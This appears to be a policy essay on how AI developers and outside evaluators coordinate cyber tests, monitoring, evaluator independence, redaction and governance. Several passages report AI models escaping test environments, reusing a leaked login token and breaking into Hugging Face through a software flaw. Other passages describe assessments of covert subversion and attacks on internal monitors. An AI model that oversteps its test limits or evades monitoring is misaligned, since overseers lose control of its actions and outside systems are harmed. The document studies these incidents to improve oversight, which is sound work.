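An interface specification for a cyber test would state whether the environment can reach the internet and by what route, which systems the model may touch, which safeguards are off, what the prompt contains, who is monitoring the run and who can stop it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees most of these points with outside testers. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each setup with its customers. Neither has a single standard text to copy. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July leaves the configuration of test environments to other guides, including one from NIST and one from METR.

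If the companies really misunderstood each other, one line about internet access, signed by both, would probably have exposed the misunderstanding. That line would not have prevented a misconfiguration, because both companies would have signed it and the machines would still have had a connection. The engineers on Mars Climate Orbiter lost the spacecraft even though they had a correct specification.

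A specification can also omit a necessary instruction. In a separate test that began on 25 July, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it contained no instructions on how to use the open internet. Investigators counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused a login token that another developer's model had left in public view. UK AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

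Hospitals have much better evidence that standard hand-offs reduce errors. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer, Nancy Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS, a programme for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for the parts of a hand-off: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. The researchers compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after the programme began.

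| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while unpreventable harm did not change meaningfully. This makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Hand-offs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

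The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospitals may account for some of the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. I-PASS also combined the hand-off format with training, observation and feedback, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. The doctors shared a profession and an employer and made hand-offs every day, so they could practise and researchers could count errors. AI partners hand over work far less often and may not notice an error for months.

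I-PASS also works through conversation, which can't correct a false belief that both people hold. If staff at Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was sealed, one would have said so, the other would have repeated it back, and the test would have gone ahead. I-PASS is therefore decent evidence that partners can reduce misunderstandings, but not much evidence that they can reduce misconfigurations.

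### Joint checks before a run

Finding a misconfiguration requires testing the real system. Before a cyber test, one partner could try to reach an outside address from the machine the model will use, while the other watches the network. The equivalent for Mars Climate Orbiter would have been to run a thruster firing of known size through both organisations' software and compare the results. The error, a factor of 4.45, would have been obvious.

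Watching a few trial runs of the model is a poor substitute for checking for open connections directly. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would show no incidents about 90% of the time. A direct check could have found the open connection before any model used it.

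Checks of this kind matter more as the number of shared settings grows, because each setting adds another chance of error. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test depends on 20 settings and each has an independent 1% chance of differing from what one of the partners believes. The chance that at least one differs is 18%. If a joint check catches nine in ten of these errors, the chance falls to about 2%.

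The check has to come after the last change to the setup. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation and uses different settings for different simulations, so a check on the first morning could be out of date by the afternoon. Software can repeat the connection test at the start of every run and stop the run if the test reaches anything outside the simulation. It can also check whether the fictional target's name matches a live website. Neither test needs a meeting, which helps on such a short schedule.

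Even a perfect check would not stop every escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got out of an OpenAI test through a software flaw that nobody knew about, so they would have escaped even if a connection test that morning had found the environment sealed.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. However, Irregular argues that it can't test some threats properly without controlled internet access.

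### Live monitoring by a named party

UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after its test began. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

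The comparison favours live monitoring, but it is slightly unfair to Anthropic and Irregular, which thought there was no traffic to watch. UK AISI knew that its models had internet access, so it had an obvious reason to watch the traffic.

Irregular says monitoring is hard because cyber test logs are full of attacks, nearly all legitimate, and ordinary tools flag most of them. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, staff would have to read about 1,400 false alarms to find six real cases. Staff who instead read a random 1% of the transcripts would miss all six about 94% of the time.

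A sealed environment is much easier to monitor. No traffic should leave it, so any outgoing traffic shows that something is wrong, and nobody has to judge whether the model's behaviour looks suspicious. This check would have worked for the tests that Anthropic thought were offline. When a test deliberately allows internet access, staff have to decide which outside connections are acceptable, so they need more monitoring.

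Partners should also agree on which of them will do the monitoring. When two companies both have logs, each can assume the other is reading them, just as the American pilots over Iraq each assumed the other had identified the helicopters. The company that runs the environment is usually the better choice, because it sees the traffic first and can cut the connection without asking anyone. The developer knows more about how its model behaves, so it could supply someone to interpret what the monitors find.

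Even a good monitor can respond too late. Mythos 5's software was online for only about an hour, so even a response as fast as UK AISI's might have come too late for some of the 15 systems that ran it. An automatic cut-off would be faster, but its false alarms would interrupt legitimate tests.

In response, Anthropic has added real-time monitoring and hardened its test environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). It is also introducing new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It is too early to tell whether the changes work.

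### A record of the setup

When partners discover a fault in a test environment, they need to know which earlier tests had the same fault. An opinion column in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the environment version, the network access allowed, the list of targets and the safeguards in use. The author also wants contracts to require an evaluator to warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test, and to trace a customer's past runs on request.

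A reliable record of which runs had a live internet connection could have shortened the search afterwards, though it would not have kept the models offline. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July but missed the January incident, which it found only after a scan of some 481 million transcripts. With such a record, its staff could have started with the connected runs. The four developers could also have compared their records to see whether they had all used the same faulty environment, which outsiders still can't establish from the published accounts.

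The record has to show what network access the machines actually had. If staff had copied the network setting from the plan, they would have entered "no internet access" for every affected run. The software that tests the connection at the start of a run could write its result directly into the record, where both partners can read it.

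## How pay, selection and publication rights shape outside evaluations

An evaluator can test a model well, in a sealed environment, and still describe the result too favourably. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators, pay many of them and can replace any of them, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose its next job. It can avoid that without lying, by accepting a narrower question, putting a worrying result in an appendix, or dropping a request for data that the developer seems reluctant to share.

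Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer renews a strict evaluator's contract half the time and a lenient one's 95% of the time. If *r* is the chance of renewal after each job, an evaluator can expect *r*/(1 − *r*) further jobs, so the strict evaluator can expect one and the lenient one 19. METR depends on developers for access instead of fees, but a developer can also decline to renew access.

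The choice of evaluator can skew results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators miss a certain hazard 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the time because their methods differ. A developer that picked one at random would get a test that misses the hazard 22% of the time on average, compared with 40% if it picked the evaluator least likely to raise an alarm. The developer might do this unintentionally, since the evaluator that finds the least is often also the easiest to work with.

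Developers can also leave out an evaluator they have used before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that this caused concern inside the institute. Even a well-funded government institute therefore depends on the developer's goodwill for pre-release access, though the refusal is not evidence that Anthropic wanted a softer test.

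### What pollution and factory audits show

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the board. They randomly assigned 233 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left another 240 under the old one.

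The new system changed four things:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

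Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, which honest measurements would not have done. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for plants in the new system but kept misreporting for plants in the old one. The same people with the same equipment reported differently when the incentives changed, so the false reports can't have come mainly from incompetence or a few dishonest firms.

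Once auditors reported accurately, the plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the pollution board could order plants to close and tended to reserve that penalty for extreme cases.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy there than others. The setting also suited auditing unusually well, because the law required the audits, there were many auditors, and anyone with the right instrument could measure the same chimney again.

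*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined a similar conflict on a larger scale but without random assignment, using nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied global brands. The auditors checked working conditions such as child labour, safety and pay. They reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor on the team had inspected that factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

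These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial. The result on repeat visits is more troubling for AI, because embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices for months and get to know the people whose work they assess.

### The terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. In the difficult talks that followed, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

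In October, Anthropic described three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the text |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. METR covers its own costs. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents and the company's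 practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR can't see, while UA.News lists the same three as things Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference hardly matters for customer data, but it matters a good deal for model architecture, because METR could take details it couldn't publish into account only if it had seen them.

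SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. It is reasonable to ask SecureBio to show first that it can handle confidential material. But this also means that SecureBio is deciding how critical to be of Anthropic's work while hoping for better terms from the company.

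Accenture's position is the closest to that of the old Gujarat auditors. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic funds this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A harsh evaluation could also hurt sales that Accenture hopes to make. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

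Anthropic said it was paying because of the urgency, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence from the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. METR meets this criterion, but Accenture doesn't, unless Anthropic regards Accenture's work as something other than independent evaluation.

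On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture's work with Claude seems to break the second condition. An evaluator could meet all three and still have most of the incentives that distorted Gujarat's audits, because a developer could choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and decline to renew the contract after a harsh report.

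Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it uses free tokens from the companies for research, engineering and evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Money is not METR's most pressing need, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Personal ties are harder to rule out in a small field where many people have worked together, and a ban on former colleagues would disqualify some of the few people able to do the work.

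Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The regulator appoints the examiners, and the bank can't remove them. Familiarity was still a problem. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University who reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found that examiners often deferred to the banks they were supposed to supervise. METR's staff at Anthropic also work closely with the people they assess, but they have none of the examiners' legal protection.

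### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, each for a different task. Apollo published its own account, which describes the terms most fully. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that account alongside OpenAI's announcement, so readers can compare Apollo's position with METR's at Anthropic.

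| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
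| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions; Apollo may explain the effect |

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The assessment covers four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But any confidential evidence behind the finding can be redacted, and readers would then have to take the finding on trust.

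Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning from a monitoring system. Under the confirmation rule, Apollo can publish this if it finds the warning in the records. If there is no record, Apollo can publish the account only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, which are a real danger when outsiders spend only four months in a large company. But it also gives OpenAI the most control when interviews are most valuable, which is when someone knows of a problem that nobody wrote down.

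An employee whom OpenAI has not approved may also hesitate to contact Apollo, since Apollo would have to involve the company before they could talk properly. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would let an evaluator see what staff tell one another when no assessor is present.

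METR's first assessment under its agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.) Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the output of OpenAI's monitors. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

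Even a limited agreement is better than relying on invitations, because an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a strong reason to avoid offending the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site, and later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. According to Mother Jones, it has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion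 and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire can't easily evaluate a training run that it also helps to debug.

The METR and Goodfire cases do not support a simple ranking of the two developers. METR will work at both. OpenAI has given it access to one area central to the risk of misbehaving models, while Anthropic's terms are broader but new, and had produced no report by mid-November. An earlier exercise at OpenAI did lead to a report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore lets evaluators publish some unwelcome results.

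OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It is right about standards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that the European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define it, and that the field has no common way to describe levels of access. But Altman was clearer in September, when he promised access like an employee's, and few employees need approval for each colleague they talk to.

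### METR's report on Anthropic

A report METR published on 5 November shows what redaction does in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

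METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

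Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information but not to change those conclusions. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it printed a table of the main kinds of evidence showing which ones it could discuss. It also warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

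That uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful. A competent evaluator will probably read clear evidence correctly, so readers lose little by not seeing it. Outside readers are more likely to catch a mistake when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose METR had a 20% chance of misreading the evidence, and outside readers would have caught half of such errors. Publishing the evidence would then have cut the chance of an uncorrected error from 20% to 10%.

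METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the result. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so readers can't examine one of the conclusions they would most want to check.

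The redactions may also have drawn public attention to weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's progress. But the number stayed in the public version, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed it among the report's main points. Readers who see only the weaker evidence may form a less accurate picture than the evaluator had.

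Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said the company was still weighing it.

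The second reason is serious, because a public recipe for faster AI research would be a bad result for a safety evaluation. But the commercial and safety reasons support the same deletions, so an outsider can't tell which one led to any particular deletion. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it unusually strong reasons to control what people learned about its research. Danger from rivals is a reason to keep evidence from them, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government institute or another evaluator that could read it in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow.

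The public still learned things from the report that it would not otherwise have known. METR had seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. Only an evaluator with access to both versions and the right to publish its conclusions could have made that comparison public. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. Anthropic kept working with METR after that criticism.

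These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding about doubled speed. That finding alarmed people who worry about loss of control, but a company about to sell shares might not mind investors reading that its research is accelerating.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stands against that policy. If it disagrees with her, outsiders will have to choose between the two interpretations without seeing the redacted evidence, and Anthropic decided what to redact.

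McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, but only narrow categories from the reports of METR's embedded staff. Under those newer terms, much of the missing evidence might be publishable, depending on how Anthropic interprets the categories. If a chart of how quickly its algorithms improve counts as "model architecture", Anthropic could redact nearly as much as it could from the November report.

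### Gujarat's remedies with few evaluators

Central payment is the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy, because it works even when only one evaluator is qualified. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund could pay evaluators a set rate for each kind of assessment. Accenture could then do its evaluation work without a contract with Anthropic, although it would still have other business with the company. Anthropic says it wants pooled funding in the long run.

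METR's experience suggests that independent money would remove the fear of losing a fee but not the fear of losing access. METR already refuses payment, yet for its Frontier Risk Report it set a high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. An evaluator therefore also needs a fixed term of, say, two years that the developer can't cut short without publishing a reason. Whether the evaluator got one further job or 19 would then no longer depend on each report. The developer could still decline to renew, so the pressure would return in the last few months.

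Random assignment works only if several evaluators are qualified. Where three organisations can test for the same hazard, a lottery would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but for some questions there may be only one qualified evaluator. Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further, since an evaluator with other business at a company should be excluded from that company's draw. A developer would also have to give access to whichever organisation was drawn, even one that had recently suffered a security breach. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

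Evaluators could instead choose at random what they look at and whom they interview. Suppose 100 people worked on a model and five of them know of a serious problem. If an evaluator interviews 20 people chosen at random, there is a 68% chance that they include at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be close to zero. Evaluators can also select training runs, transcripts and internal messages at random, and doing so needs no extra evaluators. Apollo's agreement would have to change significantly, because it has OpenAI approve the people Apollo may talk to. Interviews would also have to be private, because people who know of a problem may keep quiet in front of their employer.

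The repeat-visit problem calls for a different kind of rotation, such as replacing two of METR's six people at Anthropic every few months so that nobody stays long enough to become part of the team. Departing evaluators would take knowledge with them. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times within 11 weeks as it learned more, so an evaluator who left after a month would have reached the wrong conclusion. Staggered replacement keeps some experienced people in place, but it requires more qualified staff than a permanent team does.

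Back-checks could work if the second team has a fair chance of noticing a softened report. Let *g* be what an evaluator gains by softening, *L* what it loses if someone exposes it, *c* the share of reports that a second team checks, and *d* the chance that the check exposes the softening. An evaluator that cares only about its own interests will report honestly if:

*c* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Suppose an evaluator would lose ten times as much from being exposed as it would gain from softening a report. To deter softening, the share of reports checked (*c*) times the chance that a check catches a softened report (*d*) must then be above 10%. In Gujarat, a second measurement of the same chimney would usually reveal a false reading, so checking somewhat more than one report in ten would be enough. If a second AI evaluator would notice a softened report only 20% of the time, it would have to check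 more than half of them. If it would notice less than 10% of the time, even checking every report wouldn't be enough.

Developers can raise *d* by keeping the exact model version, test environment, logs and unredacted draft that the first evaluator examined. Inspectors can recheck a plant's chimney a week later, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. Planting hazards would also raise *d*, because the second team would know what the first should have found.

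Redactions may be the best place to start back-checks, since checking them would take a handful of people a few days. A reviewer from outside both organisations would read the full text in confidence and publish a short opinion on whether the redactions fit the agreed categories and whether the conclusions follow from the redacted evidence. METR did something similar for Anthropic in March, when it read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). Nobody did this for METR's November report. UK AISI would be a natural candidate because it has security-cleared staff and does not need METR's approval, though Anthropic would have to agree and has lately been more selective about what it gives the institute.

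Accuracy bonuses are the hardest part of the Gujarat package to transfer because somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards, and for many AI hazards nobody can. Where evaluators search for planted hazards, they could receive a bonus for finding them and a penalty for false alarms. The open letter's third condition could prevent this, as it rules out any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. In Gujarat, the auditors' pay depended on whether a second measurement agreed with theirs, not on whether the plant looked clean or dirty. A future version of the letter could therefore allow pay that depends on accuracy and still forbid pay that depends on whether the result is favourable.

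All of these changes are meant to make reports truthful. Plants in Gujarat cut their emissions because the board that received the reports could shut them down, and the worst polluters knew this. Anthropic and OpenAI receive their embedded evaluators' findings first and decide for themselves how to respond.

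## Who coordinates the partners, and with what results

Even when every evaluator is honest, a programme can have gaps between the areas they cover. Somebody has to decide who tests what, tell each partner what the others have changed, and notice when nobody is responsible for a task. The partners can share this work, leave it to one member or set up a separate organisation to do it.

### Three forms of governance

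Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, define a network as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a shared goal as well as their own. They describe three ways to run one:

- Under shared governance, the members decide everything together, in regular meetings or informally.
- A lead organisation is a member that makes the main decisions and coordinates the others while doing its own share of the work. In community health care, this is often a hospital.
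- A coordinating body exists only to run the network. It can be one person or an office with a director, staff and a board of members, and either the members or a government can create it.

Provan and Kenis name four conditions that affect which form will work, and three tensions that managers face whichever form they choose. The first four rows below give the conditions that suit each form. The last three show which side of the tension each form tends to favour.

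| | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Centred on a few members | Fairly widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on shared goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for skills in running the network | Low | Moderate | High |
| Efficiency or including everyone | Including everyone | Efficiency | Mostly efficiency |
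| Standing with members or with outsiders | Members | Outsiders | Each in turn |
| Flexibility or stability | Flexibility | Stability | Stability |

Members who govern together all have to trust one another, whereas a lead organisation can manage with a separate relationship with each member. A coordinating body requires less trust among members than governing together does, but more than a lead organisation does, because the members have to supervise it together.

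Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. In larger groups, members either neglect the network's problems or spend a lot of time on meetings. Ten partners who all deal directly with one another have 45 relationships to maintain, compared with ten if each deals only with a coordinating body.

A lead organisation can make decisions for members who disagree about goals, at least for a while. A coordinating body needs more agreement among its members, because it relies on a board of members who care about the network as a whole. The more members depend on one another's work, the more the network needs people who can check quality, settle disputes and deal with funders, and the members may have nobody with those skills.

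These tensions can weaken a network even if its form of governance suits it. Under shared governance, a few members often end up doing most of the work and burn out. A lead organisation saves everyone time, but the others may lose interest if the network starts to serve mainly the leader's needs. A coordinating body can speak to funders and governments for the whole network, but the network's members may feel left out.

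The four conditions can also favour different forms. AI evaluation involves many organisations and difficult technical work, which favours a coordinating body, but developers and evaluators agree only loosely on what they want from a test, which favours a lead organisation. Provan and Kenis expect a form to work less well the more conditions it fails to match, but they don't establish which condition matters most. They offered their claims as propositions to test, and although researchers have widely adopted their vocabulary, the theory still needs more testing.

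The developer leads most AI tests today. It chooses the partners, controls access and receives the results, so it has the most power over a test of its own work. A hospital that leads a group of clinics also has its own interests, but the clinics aren't there to judge the hospital.

### Mental health care in four cities

Provan and Milward (1995), in *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, compared the networks of agencies that provided mental health care in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. They used surveys, interviews, documents and observation to study how the agencies worked together. To judge how well each network served people, they collected outcome data from samples of clients, their families and their case managers, and combined the data for each city.

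Providence had the most effective network, run through one central agency. Many direct links among agencies were not enough to produce good results. Provan and Milward also connected effectiveness with direct control by the outside funder, a stable system and adequate money. Stability seemed to help even where money was short.

Four cities are too few to separate four explanations. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and four cities can show at most four. The central agency in Providence may have made the network work well, or it may have become central because the network already worked well. USC Bedrosian Center's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, which announces a talk by Joerg Raab of Tilburg University, describes the four-city study as one of the few on the effectiveness of whole networks. Raab's work begins by closely replicating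 that study with added data.

The finding on stability raises a concern about AI testing, where partners often renegotiate access, timing and scope for each model. An evaluator that sees a developer's staff for four days before a release learns much less about what the developer does well and badly than mental health agencies learn about one another by referring clients every week.

### HealthCare.gov with nobody in charge

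HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans in most states buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the government's largest health programmes, had to open it by October 2013. CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to *Federal Marketplace*, a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General. Before the launch, CMS did not plan for a lead systems integrator to make sure that the contractors' separate pieces worked together.

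In a case study based on interviews with 86 people and thousands of documents, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found that CMS's technical leaders believed CMS itself was the integrator. But few people at CMS had experience integrating a project this large, and its leaders never clearly defined the role. Policy staff worked in one division, technical staff in another and contract managers in a third. When investigators asked who had led the project, several staff named posts that were vacant, and staff named four different divisions as the lead.

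CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, but they didn't reach everyone who needed them. One consulting firm's 11 reports on the technical work went only to technical staff, while another firm's advice on management went only to senior officials. By January 2013, the most common advice to senior leaders was to put one entity in charge and stop changing the policy.

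CMS tried to appoint a leader in early 2013, when it gave the job to its chief operating officer. It never formally announced the appointment, though one member of staff recalled that "the group sort of knew". It also never set out clear responsibilities, and the officer kept the old job as well, with no deputy.

Authority over spending was also unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Healthcare.gov* (2014) that CMS developed the site without effective planning or oversight. BioCentury's *GAO* reported that a GAO director had found about 40 cases in which CMS staff wrongly authorised extra spending by contractors. California Healthline's *GAO* put that spending at $30 million.

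The first fault CMS had to deal with came partly from a misunderstanding between partners. QSSI, the contractor that built the system for creating accounts, thought visitors could look at insurance plans without an account, so it underestimated how many people its system would have to handle. CMS had postponed the planned tool for browsing plans, and the tool would have required an account anyway. An integrator would have been the obvious person to ask QSSI how many visitors it expected and why. A test of the whole site might also have exposed the problem, but the pieces arrived too late to run one. A CMS official said that the site's core software was the bigger problem, but that staff couldn't see how bad it was until they had dealt with the account system.

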